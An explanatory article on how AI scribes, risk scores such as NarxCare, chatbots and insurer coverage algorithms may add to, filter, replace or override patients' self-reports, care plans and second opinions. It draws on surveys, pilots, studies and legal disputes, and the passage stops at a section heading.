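# How far AI systems in healthcare displace patient self-report, care planning and second opinions

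## What it means to displace a patient's report, a care plan or a second opinion

Healthcare organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft clinical notes, score patients for risk, answer medical questions and advise insurers on what to pay for. Much of this work used to depend on a person's report or judgment, such as a patient's description of a pain, a plan agreed between doctor and patient, or a colleague's second look at a scan. Displacement means that an AI output takes the place of such a report or judgment, which can then no longer change the outcome. Many uses of AI in medicine instead add information and leave the person's contribution in place. The two kinds of use can look identical to an outside observer, so telling them apart takes some care.

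### What the three contribute

Self-report is what a patient says about symptoms, history, function or wishes, in conversation or on a questionnaire. Clinicians depend on it because some of what they treat has no other direct measure. An X-ray can show a worn joint but not how much it hurts, and two people with similar X-rays can differ greatly in pain. Clinicians also rely on patients to tell them about low mood, whether they can manage the stairs at home, and what risks they would accept for a longer life. Questionnaires make these reports easier to compare over time, for instance by having patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, but the rating is still the patient's own account. Self-report is imperfect because people forget dates, misname their medicines and understate how much they drink.

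A care plan is the agreed record of a patient's goals, treatments and support, and who provides them. For example, a woman with heart failure and painful arthritis may want to walk to her daughter's house, but common anti-inflammatory painkillers can make heart failure worse. Doctors can't tell from the guidelines for either disease whether she would rather accept some added risk or stay safer and move less. Her care plan records her preference, the treatment that follows from it and the nurse who will check her weight each week. A competent doctor could list the right doses without meeting her, but without her preference the document would be a treatment schedule, not a care plan.

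A second opinion is a fresh assessment of the same case by someone other than the first assessor. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, sort second opinions by what prompts them. Some are patient-initiated, as when a patient asks another doctor to check a diagnosis or to say whether an operation is necessary. Others are clinician-initiated, often informally, when a doctor is unsure or wants a colleague's special expertise. Institutional second opinions happen because a rule requires them. In German breast cancer screening, for example, a second expert automatically checks the first one's diagnosis. This practice is generally called double reading, in which two readers assess the same scan and a rule settles any disagreement. Case conferences, where several specialists discuss one patient, also count as institutional. Kempt and Nagel expect the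 second doctor to take as much care as if nobody had looked before, regardless of what prompted the second opinion.

A second doctor's agreement gives the first doctor grounds for confidence, while disagreement gives both a reason to look again. The second doctor may also conclude that there isn't enough evidence for any diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a repeat expert review changed the treatment, in some settings more often than it changed the diagnosis. The paper adds that it is not always possible to determine which opinion was more accurate.

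A second reader catches more of what the first one missed when the two judge independently. Suppose that each reader misses 20 of every 100 cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both overlook the same cancer only 4 times in 100 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), and a clinic that follows up anything either reader flags will catch 96. If the second reader repeats the first one's judgments, the clinic still misses 20 and has paid for a reading that added nothing. Real readers fall between these two cases, since they have similar training and tend to find the same scans difficult. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the second reader forming a view before learning the first one's.

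### The tools and how widely clinicians use them

Four kinds of AI are relevant to these contributions. An ambient scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts the clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign. A risk score is a number that a statistical or machine-learning model computes from a patient's records to estimate the chance of an event, such as a return to hospital within a month. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can converse, summarise and draft documents. An LLM chatbot uses one to answer questions from patients or clinicians. A coverage algorithm compares a treatment request with an insurer's rules or earlier patients' records, and recommends whether the insurer should pay and for how long. Insurers use it in utilisation review, their check on whether a treatment is medically necessary.

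The most detailed recent figures on scribes come from the United Kingdom. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) surveyed 598 general practitioners (GPs) in September and October 2025. They found that 40% were using a scribe, most often Heidi Health, and that these GPs used it in 60% of their consultations on average. Another 23% had used one and stopped. The 40% may well be too high for the profession as a whole. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs from a different panel in August 2025, found that 14% were using one, and a few weeks of growth cannot explain the difference. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* found that 28% of 2,108 GPs used AI tools of any kind. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company, and their respondents were younger and more often male than GPs in general. Weighting the answers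 by sex and role raised the figure slightly, to 43%, but it cannot correct for the possibility that the survey attracted doctors who already favoured scribes, which one of the patient representatives advising the team had worried about.

Fewer figures cover only care plans. In early 2026, 30% of US physicians were using AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. The survey combines the three kinds of document, so the share for care plans alone could be much smaller. Risk scores have been around longer. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024.

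Chatbots have spread fastest. OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' medical questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Three of the study's authors work for the company, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* describes a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, which found that some clinicians also use AI for second opinions on complex cases. For coverage algorithms, the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 71% of US companies selling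 individual major medical insurance told regulators they were either using AI for utilisation management or exploring it.

These tools overlap in what they do. Of the 216 current scribe users who told Derksen and colleagues how they used the software, 20 described help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms or cross-checking a management plan. A product that a practice bought to take notes can therefore give something like a second opinion.

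### Three questions

Adoption figures count users, so they cannot show whether a patient's report or a doctor's judgment still had any effect on a decision. That requires examining individual decisions to see whether anyone still obtained the person's report or judgment, whether it reached the decision-maker separately from the AI output, and whether it could have changed the outcome.

When a patient's account agrees with a risk score, it has no visible effect on the decision, but it has not been displaced if a contrary account would have counted. The test is whether the result would have differed if the patient had said the opposite, or if the doctor had judged the opposite. The answers distinguish four effects that an AI output can have on a person's contribution.

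| Effect of the AI output | Did anyone obtain the contribution? | Did it arrive separately? | Could it have changed the outcome? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | Yes | Yes | Yes | A doctor hears the patient out, then looks at a risk score |
| Filters | Yes | No | Only the part that the AI output kept | A specialist knows the patient's account only from an AI-drafted note |
| Replaces | No | No | No | A clinic drops its second reader and runs software on the scan |
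| Overrides | Yes | Yes | No | An insurer's reviewer reads the doctor's letter but must keep to the algorithm's end date |

Replacing or overriding a patient's report, a care plan or a second opinion displaces it outright. Filtering displaces only what gets left out, and it is the hardest of the four to notice because a specialist who never received a sentence has no way to know it is missing. People also filter information, as when a hurried doctor leaves details out of a referral letter.

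The same tool can also fall in different rows for different people. A scribe's draft is an addition for the GP, who heard the patient directly, but a filter for the hospital specialist who reads the note a month later. Whether a scribe displaces self-report therefore depends on who is deciding and what else that person has to go on.

### Two doctors and one signature

Two invented cases show what the questions can reveal. In the first, a 78-year-old man who lives alone is recovering from pneumonia in hospital. A nurse has noted in his file that he feels dizzy when he stands. An AI system recommends sending him home today.

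In one version, the doctor has thirty such recommendations to review and signs this one without opening the file. The doctor hasn't judged the case, so the software has replaced the doctor's judgment. The nurse wrote down what the patient said, but his words affect the decision only if the system takes account of them. If he had told the nurse that he had fainted twice, the doctor would still have signed.

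In the other version, the doctor reads the file first and decides to keep the man in for another night. The doctor then opens the AI's recommendation, which cites two easily missed entries: the ward stopped one of his blood pressure tablets two days ago, and his readings on standing have been normal since. The doctor checks both entries, asks the man at his bedside about the dizziness, hears that it has gone, and signs the form. The man goes home with the same signature on the form as in the first version. But here the AI added to the doctor's judgement and the patient's report without displacing either, because the doctor had formed a view before seeing the AI output and was free to keep to it, and the man would have stayed if he had said he was still dizzy.

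Someone might object that being persuaded by a machine is only a slower way of giving in to it. Kempt and Nagel's work offers grounds for this objection. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one gives way or both see what is missing. The diagnostic systems that Kempt and Nagel had in mind in 2021 gave a conclusion without reasons that a doctor could challenge, so a doctor told only "discharge" could obey or refuse but not be persuaded. LLMs do write out reasons and answer follow-up questions, but Bokov and colleagues point to research showing that a model's written rationale can justify, after the fact, a decision that other information drove. In the invented case, though, the doctor did not have to trust the rationale. The tablet and the readings were in the file and the patient was down the corridor, so the doctor could check the evidence directly, and it hardly matters whether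 that evidence produced the software's conclusion.

A harder case is the doctor who still disagrees but signs because refusing would mean filling in a form and calling a manager. That doctor could have changed the outcome, but only by taking on the extra work. The answer to the last of the three questions is then a matter of degree, and it depends on how hard it is to refuse on that ward.

The signature is the same in every version, but it does settle who answers for the decision. Kempt and Nagel note that legal responsibility generally stays with the physician in charge, and NHS England told GPs in June 2025 that liability for AI scribes lies with the individual user or the practice. Liability gives a doctor a reason to read before signing, but it is poor evidence that the doctor did. At the University of California, San Francisco, where about 70% of physicians use a scribe, no technical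 mechanism confirms that a physician has read a note before signing it, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Better evidence would be whether the doctor recorded a view before seeing the AI output, and how often doctors depart from the system's recommendations. Even a long run without departures would be ambiguous, since the system might have been right each time.

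### Automation bias and fallible people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. It explains how a separate judgment can be available and still have no effect. Relying on an instrument with a good record is usually sensible, but it becomes automation bias when a person disregards evidence against the output. A good record also makes people check less. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that a doctor who has just seen 49 perfect notes will not read the fiftieth with full attention. The risk is probably greatest where the clinician is least able to check. A French-language commentary on the chatbot study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), makes this point about the 35% to 88% of questions, depending on specialty, that fell outside the doctor's own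 field.

There is a serious case that displacement can be good for patients, and none of this shows that it is bad for them. Doctors interrupt, mishear and write up notes from memory. They also often disagree with one another, which is one reason breast screening has a second reader. If software diagnoses more accurately than the average physician, a hospital that refuses it for lack of a proper procedure is choosing worse diagnoses. Kempt and Nagel take this argument seriously, though they want a human second opinion wherever the AI and the doctor seriously disagree. An AI scribe that omits part of what a patient says may still record more than the doctor would have typed. Nobody knows how often this happens, because researchers have yet to establish how the risks of scribes compare with ordinary human error.

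Critics of this displacement accept that doctors err but doubt that average accuracy is the right measure. Sometimes only the patient can notice a particular mistake, such as a record that still lists a medicine he stopped taking in March. A system that is right more often overall can still remove the one check that would have caught the mistake. A second reader who defers to the software adds no independent check, like one who copies the first reader's conclusion.

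The strength of each argument depends on what the AI displaces. When a doctor and a program disagree about a tumour, a biopsy can usually show which was right, and a hospital can record how often each is correct. But predictions about a patient's pain, or about the risks they would accept, have to be checked against the patient's own report. A model that estimates pain from facial expressions or medical records may agree with patients most of the time. When it disagrees, its developers have no better measurement to show that the model is right, so the argument from accuracy is much weaker.

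## AI-written notes and the patient's account

Much of what an ambient scribe records is patient self-report. How much of it reaches a specialist or insurer who has only the note depends on how the conversation is turned into the signed record.

### From speech to record

Suppose a woman tells her GP, "I've been worn out since I started the new tablets, and my skirts are hanging off me." She has reported two symptoms, said when one began and hinted at the cause. Her sentence goes through several steps before anyone else reads it, and each step can introduce an error.

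A patient may withhold information if she knows that software is recording her. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, reports a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults that the watchdog commissioned in April 2026. In the poll, 48% said they would be comfortable with a scribe during a routine health check, but only 29% when discussing sexual health, 28% mental health and 23% domestic abuse. One patient, who had not known about the scribe, told Healthwatch, "I certainly would not have shared some of what I did". The poll can't show how much patients hold back, because people who dislike scribes may still speak freely in front of one.

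An AI scribe's microphone records only the sound of the consultation. If a patient points to her stomach and says "it hurts here", the recording doesn't show where. Maxim Topaz, who researches AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that scribes underrepresent non-verbal cues, examination findings that the doctor doesn't say aloud, and worries that a patient mentions only in passing.

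Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript. Accents, speech difficulties and drugs with similar names cause mistakes, and one missing short word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who received a false report of demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", and the scribe had dropped the "null". Nobody can tell from the finished text whether the word was lost in transcription or at a later step.

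The software also has to work out who said what. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, lists such mistakes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. One draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Another attributed the clinician's comment about a side effect to the patient. The doctor who found the second mistake considered it minor, but it put a self-report into the record that the patient never gave, and a later doctor might change the medicine because of it.

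Next, an LLM condenses the transcript into a note with standard headings and clinical language. The woman's sentence might become "fatigue, weight loss", without the new tablets that could explain both. Doctors in the Davis pilot found a similar draft, which left out a patient's discussion of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and rated the omission 4 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 5. Other drafts added false details, such as that a patient had diabetes or was taking methadone. LLMs produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, so they can fill a gap with something common in similar notes.

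In a *Lancet* viewpoint that Durham University summarises, Angela Woods and two co-authors argue that an AI scribe works more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer, because it selects and rephrases what is said. They fear that records will lose patients' emotions, circumstances and own explanations of their illness. In BJGP Life's *Artificial intelligence scribes in general practice*, a GP similarly complains that the software replaces a patient's words and emphasis with standard medical language. A doctor who turns "worn out" into "fatigue", as doctors always have, has at least heard the patient's words and decided what to leave out.

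The clinician then edits the draft and signs it. In the 960 notes with editing data from the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unedited. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Light editing is not alarming in itself, since about two-thirds of the drafts that doctors formally assessed got a perfect score. But an unedited note looks the same whether the doctor checked every line or none.

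Once the doctor has signed the note, other people and software rely on it. A specialist reads it before meeting the woman, an insurer's reviewer searches it for evidence that a scan is necessary, and a risk score may use its diagnoses. Sometimes a second LLM summarises it again. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes research in which Gemma, a Google model, played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. If the first summary dropped the remark about the tablets, later readers wouldn't learn of it unless someone asked the woman and she repeated it.

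### Why omissions are harder to catch than inventions

A doctor can often spot something the AI made up just by reading the note, such as "methadone" in the note of a patient who has never taken it. To spot an omission, the doctor has to remember the consultation well enough to notice what was left out, perhaps after seeing several other patients. Topaz adds that the rest of the note still reads coherently, so nothing prompts the doctor to look for a gap.

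The Davis pilot gives the most detailed count of both kinds of error. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors who had volunteered to try an AI scribe, which Taylor does not name, used it for 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of their drafts before correcting them, and rated the harm each type of error they found could do if nobody fixed it.

| Type of error | Drafts affected, of 356 | Drafts where doctors rated it 4 or 5 for harm |
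|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the doctor would have included | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination, meaning content nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real content from the visit, wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Altogether, 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that the doctor considered potentially serious. At that rate, a doctor who used the scribe for 20 visits a day would see about one such draft daily. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but doctors rated a smaller share of them as serious (7 of 64 omissions, against 9 of 41 hallucinations). With numbers this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

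A more basic weakness is that the count of omissions compares the software with the doctor and not with the patient. In the survey, doctors judged, typically about four hours after the visit, whether the draft left out anything they would have put in their own note. If a patient mentioned something that the doctor also missed, or had forgotten by then, it could not appear in the 18%. To find such omissions, someone would have to compare the drafts with recordings or ask the patients. Taylor proposes checks against transcripts for future studies.

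Tests with a known script avoid the problem, because the testers know exactly what was said. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined such tests, in which 20 scribes approved by the province each summarised two simulated consultations. Seventeen missed key details about mental health in at least one consultation, and nine invented information about the patient, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. These figures count products that failed at least once and are not error rates per note. The province ran the tests before it recommended the scribes to doctors in 2024, so current versions may do better. More products omitted mental health details than invented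 information, which fits the pattern at Davis.

### How the notes compare with those people write

Human notes contain errors too, so counting an AI scribe's errors alone doesn't show whether patients are worse off. Healthwatch England found that 23% of adults had noticed inaccurate or missing details in their medical records, according to Pharmacy Business, though that figure isn't specific to AI. One patient told Healthwatch England that a clinic letter produced with a scribe was more accurate than some earlier letters.

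The largest gap between AI and human notes comes from a study at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs healthcare for US military veterans. Ashok Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary care visits with trained actors as patients. Two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. UW Medicine reports that 11 AI scribe tools and 18 clinicians, including pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the recordings. Raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

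The human notes scored higher in all ten areas rated, including accuracy and thoroughness. For a patient with acute low back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3. The gaps widened with noise and masks. The researchers' contracts prevented them from giving results for individual vendors, so a hospital can't use the study to choose a product. A few very poor tools could also have lowered the AI average.

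Other raters have found almost no difference between AI and clinician notes. Specialists used a similar instrument to score notes from 97 patient visits, and AI drafts averaged 4.20 out of 5 while notes written by specialists averaged 4.25. On the same scale, the VHA's back pain notes would score about 2.0 for the software and 4.4 for the clinicians. Such different results suggest that scores depend heavily on which tool is tested and how clear the audio is.

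The VHA clinicians also wrote under artificial conditions. They had no other patients waiting, which probably helped them, but unlike a treating doctor they had never met the patient. In a clinic, an AI scribe usually replaces a note typed in a hurry between appointments, which might be much worse than the notes these clinicians wrote. The software's notes were also judged without the corrections a doctor is supposed to make before signing. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no research had yet examined the edited notes that go into patients' records. The most useful comparison, between a corrected AI draft and a doctor's ordinary note, is therefore still missing.

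Supporters also argue that scribes help regardless of the quality of the note, because a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient, notice a wince and ask another question. Healthwatch England mentions a study across nine NHS services in London in which scribes shortened appointments and increased interaction between patients and doctors. Abridge (2025), the maker of a widely used scribe, reports that clinicians in a pilot at Sharp HealthCare in San Diego estimated that it reduced their note-writing effort by 83%. It also quotes a Sharp executive on a doctor who had forgotten a diagnosis from the examination by the end of a long visit, but found it in the scribe's draft. Vendors pick their best stories, but this one shows how a scribe can preserve something that a human note would have lost.

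Measured time savings are more modest. The American Bazaar's *The ambient AI scribe illusion* (2026) describes a *JAMA* study of 8,581 clinicians in five health systems, which used activity logs from record systems instead of asking doctors. Scribes cut documentation time by an average of 13 minutes a day, or about 40 seconds per patient for a doctor who sees 20. Activity logs can't measure listening, though, and a doctor could listen better during the visit without saving much time afterwards.

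A review by Lucas Seuren and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, published in September 2026, gives reasons to doubt that the attention scribes free up always helps the patient. It found that taking notes by hand helps clinicians to reason and to reflect on what a patient has told them. Some clinicians who used scribes did not recognise their own notes, or could not remember the patient at the next visit, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*. The review also found that AI summaries tend to favour clinical information over patients' stories, and that patients may hesitate to mention drug use, domestic abuse or mental health problems to a doctor who is using an AI scribe. The evidence is thin, so the review is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how common they are. Medical Economics reports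 that the team screened 1,333 search results and kept 27 articles, of which only 13 were empirical studies.

### More symptoms in the note, less treatment

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026), a study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, did not find that more of what patients mention leads to action when doctors use AI scribes, a result one might expect if scribes helped doctors to hear their patients. The study compared 20,302 notes from annual primary care visits at the Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's hospital systems, dating from February 2023 to February 2025. The visits fell into four groups, matched on patients' social, demographic and clinical characteristics: visits with an AI scribe, visits with a human scribe, visits in the same period with no scribe, and visits from before the scribes were introduced.

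An LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o, estimated from each note how strongly the patient showed symptoms in six areas of mental function. The estimates were significantly higher for AI-written notes in all six. Visits with an AI scribe were less likely than visits from the same period without one to lead to a psychiatric intervention, defined as a referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription (adjusted odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). At that ratio, if 20 of every 100 visits without a scribe led to an intervention, about 17 of every 100 with one would.

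One explanation is that doctors used to have to notice what a patient said in order to write it down. A doctor who types "not sleeping, tearful" has taken in both facts. An AI scribe can record the same words while the doctor is thinking about the patient's blood pressure. The note is then fuller even though the doctor has heard less, and the patient's report is recorded without affecting the decision.

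The findings could have more innocent explanations. GPT-4o scored only the notes, so a wordier style could raise the estimates even if patients had said the same things. Fewer interventions might also reflect better care, since a doctor with time to talk may find that a patient is grieving and needs a follow-up call more than a prescription. The study did not measure whether patients got better or worse.

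The scribes were also not assigned at random. Matching can balance characteristics that appear in the records, but not a doctor's interest in mental health or what happened during the visit. Suppose doctors tend to switch the scribe off when a patient starts to cry. The visits most likely to end in a referral would then be counted in the group without a scribe, and the AI group would show fewer interventions even if the software did not affect anyone's judgment. A trial that randomly assigned scribes to visits, and counted each visit in its assigned group even if the doctor switched the scribe off, could rule this out.

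The study found no clear drop in interventions when a human scribe took the notes (odds ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.11). This is weak evidence that the AI result involves more than freeing the doctor from typing. But the AI and human intervals overlap considerably, and the comparison does not establish that the two kinds of scribe have different effects.

### Social workers' records

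Social workers use similar software, often for conversations that decide what support a person will get. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, studied these tools in *Scribe and prejudice?*, published in February 2026. The report drew on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with managers and technical experts. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation that commented on the report, the research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the findings in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* and named Magic Notes and Microsoft Copilot as prominent products.

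The most serious error concerned suicide. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one social worker found the software had recorded signs of suicidal ideation, although the client had "at no point" talked about it. The social worker caught the error before it reached the case record. If it had reached the record, the next person to open the file would have had no obvious reason to doubt it, and a client who denied having such thoughts might have seemed to be hiding them.

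Other errors did reach children's records, where interviewees had seen wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat. One social worker said the way the software referred to children in her care was "horrific", and she spent a lot of time correcting it. Others found the drafts too formal and academic. The wording matters because people who grew up in care sometimes ask to read their files as adults, and the file may be the fullest account of their childhood.

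Interviewees varied widely in how carefully they checked the drafts. Some compared the draft with their memory line by line, and so saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes before pasting the text into the council's system. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work, and presumably some of those colleagues were also confident that their records were correct. Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how common the errors are, and Bruff noted that councils' own evaluations mostly measure time saved.

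Councils also disagree about which conversations the software should handle. Some ban it from statutory assessments, in which a council decides what a person needs. Dumfries and Galloway, in Scotland, uses Magic Notes in child planning meetings as well as routine ones. What a family says there about the support it wants can pass through an LLM before it reaches the child's plan. Stephen Morgan, the council's director of social work, requires staff to edit every note and take responsibility for it. He compared the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist. The comparison fits the transcription well enough, but it leaves out the risk that the software will add something false to a note, such as suicidal thoughts.

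The social workers were nevertheless enthusiastic, largely because the tools left them freer to listen. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to write. One used the time she saved for contact beyond what the law required, such as asking children how school had gone. Morgan reported savings of up to nine hours a week in a pilot and believes that children's files now contain more detail. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, accepts that the tools may produce records as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better, but worries that nobody has tested them well enough to know.

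Jed Meers of the University of York tested how carers in England feel about AI note-taking in needs assessments. His team randomly assigned them to read about an assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply when the story mentioned no check. Compared with carers who read about handwritten notes, those who read about a checked AI summary were more confident that the council would have enough information for a fair decision, but less confident that it would treat the person as a person and "not just a case". The carers were reacting to a written scenario, and people in a real assessment might feel differently.

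### Disputes over consent and accuracy

Two legal disputes in the United States concern what scribes and similar software put in the record and what their makers promise about it. The first began when a patient, Jose Saucedo, read his own notes from a July 2025 appointment at a Sharp clinic. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes his proposed class action. According to the complaint, the clinic recorded the visit with Abridge without telling him, but his notes contained statements that he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented". The complaint alleges that the software inserted such statements automatically.

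If Saucedo's allegation is true, his record contains a self-report he never made. A clinic normally uses a patient's recorded agreement as evidence that he agreed, so a patient who denies it has to dispute a document that appears to prove him wrong. Saucedo could object only because he happened to read the note. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording. By the complaint's estimate, more than 100,000 Sharp patients may have been affected. Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and an order to stop using the tool without proper consent.

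Saucedo filed the case in the San Diego Superior Court in late November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation. The court does not appear to have ruled on the allegations, so they remain unproven. Patients filed a similar case in federal court on 8 April 2026 against two other Californian providers that used Abridge, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*.

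The other dispute was about advertising. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' records and drafted notes for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals gave it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Attorney General alleged that this rate was probably inaccurate and deceptive, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

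The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces agreed either to explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, to have an outside auditor substantiate them. The settlement ended the state's investigation, so no court decided whether the figure was true. Pieces rejected the Attorney General's account. In a statement that Alder quotes in *The HIPAA Journal*, the company pointed out that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products. It added that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations by risk.

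Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries, and find no severe hallucinations, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below the advertised 1 in 100,000. In the Davis pilot, doctors assessed 356 drafts and found nine with hallucinations that they rated 4 or 5 for harm. The pilot tested a different product and used a different scale, so its results don't show that Pieces was wrong, but they give buyers a reason to ask how the company counted severe hallucinations. A hallucination rate, as usually defined, also excludes omissions, so software that dropped every patient's remark about new tablets could still have a rate of zero.

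## Risk scores and the patient's word

Ambient scribes start from what the patient said, while risk-scoring software usually starts from records of past care and can produce a score before the patient has spoken. Opioid prescribing is a hard test of how such scores affect self-report, because doctors rely on patients' accounts of their pain, and patients who misuse opioids have a reason to lie.

### What NarxCare computes

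When pharmacies across the United States dispense opioids, sedatives and stimulants, they report it to state databases called prescription drug monitoring programs. NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product, turns a patient's entries in the database into charts and scores. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*.

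Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains how the software arrives at two kinds of score. Narx Scores, one each for narcotics (opioids), sedatives and stimulants, run from 000 to 999. The first two digits rank the patient's prescriptions against those of other people in the state's database, and the last digit is the number of active prescriptions. In the company's worked example, a patient rates 84 out of 99 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose, 77 for number of prescribers, 61 for number of pharmacies and 57 for overlapping prescriptions. Opioid dose counts three times in the average, overlaps count twice and the other items once:

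(3 × 84 + 2 × 57 + 77 + 61 + 0) ÷ 8 = 63

The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the narcotic score is 632. A large dose from one doctor and a small dose from many doctors can both give a middling score, and the company tells clinicians to check the prescriptions to see which pattern applies.

Someone who takes only sedatives still gets a narcotic score above zero. Bamboo Health designed the score this way to make prescribers think about the danger of combining sedatives with narcotics. Its example is a 46-year-old woman with chronic anxiety who has a narcotic score of 30, although the database shows no opioid prescriptions for her. If she says she has never taken an opioid, a pharmacist who looks only at the score may think she is lying.

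The Overdose Risk Score comes from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the chance of an event from several inputs. Bamboo Health built the original version from the records of more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who died of unintentional overdoses between 2013 and 2016, and about 500,000 people who took controlled drugs but did not die of one. Its nine inputs all come from the prescription database. The total opioid dose over the past year carries the most weight (25% to 30%), followed by the number of pharmacies the patient used in two years. The model has no input for a diagnosis, the patient's level of pain or anything else the patient might say. It does count buprenorphine and other medicines for opioid addiction, so starting treatment can raise a patient's score. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare & the Overdose Risk Score* (2023) describes a second version that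 handles these medicines differently and shows clinicians which factors contributed most.

### How a score can outweigh a patient

Prescribers and pharmacists see the scores inside the software they already use. Buonora, Axson and colleagues (2023), in *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support*, describe scores that appear next to a patient's height, weight and allergies. Bamboo Health encourages clinicians to check them early in the visit. Patients cannot open NarxCare, though they can ask the state for the prescription data behind it. A doctor may therefore see the score before the patient describes their pain, and the patient may not know it exists.

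KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes how Elizabeth Amirault learned about her Narx Score in August 2022. She has chronic pain from sciatica, a degenerative disc disease and bone damage caused by poor blood supply. While waiting at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, for an MRI scan before a hip replacement, she told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. She recalls him answering, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She later concluded that her operations and her many doctors had raised her score, which is plausible because each additional prescriber can raise it.

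KFF Health News gives only Amirault's recollection, and the nurse practitioner may have had other reasons for refusing. If Amirault remembers the conversation correctly, he let the score override her report, though nothing in his reply suggests he thought she was lying.

A doctor who believes a patient completely may still refuse to prescribe because of a high risk score, since the possible penalties for prescribing too much include losing the licence to prescribe and going to prison. Oliva (2022), in *Dosing Discrimination*, points out that most states require prescribers to check the database, and that the Drug Enforcement Administration uses the same data to look for doctors who overprescribe. In other cases the score probably does change how a doctor interprets what the patient says. If a man asks for a particular opioid by name, the doctor may find this suspicious when his score is high,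 but otherwise assume he has taken the drug before.

### Pozzi's argument

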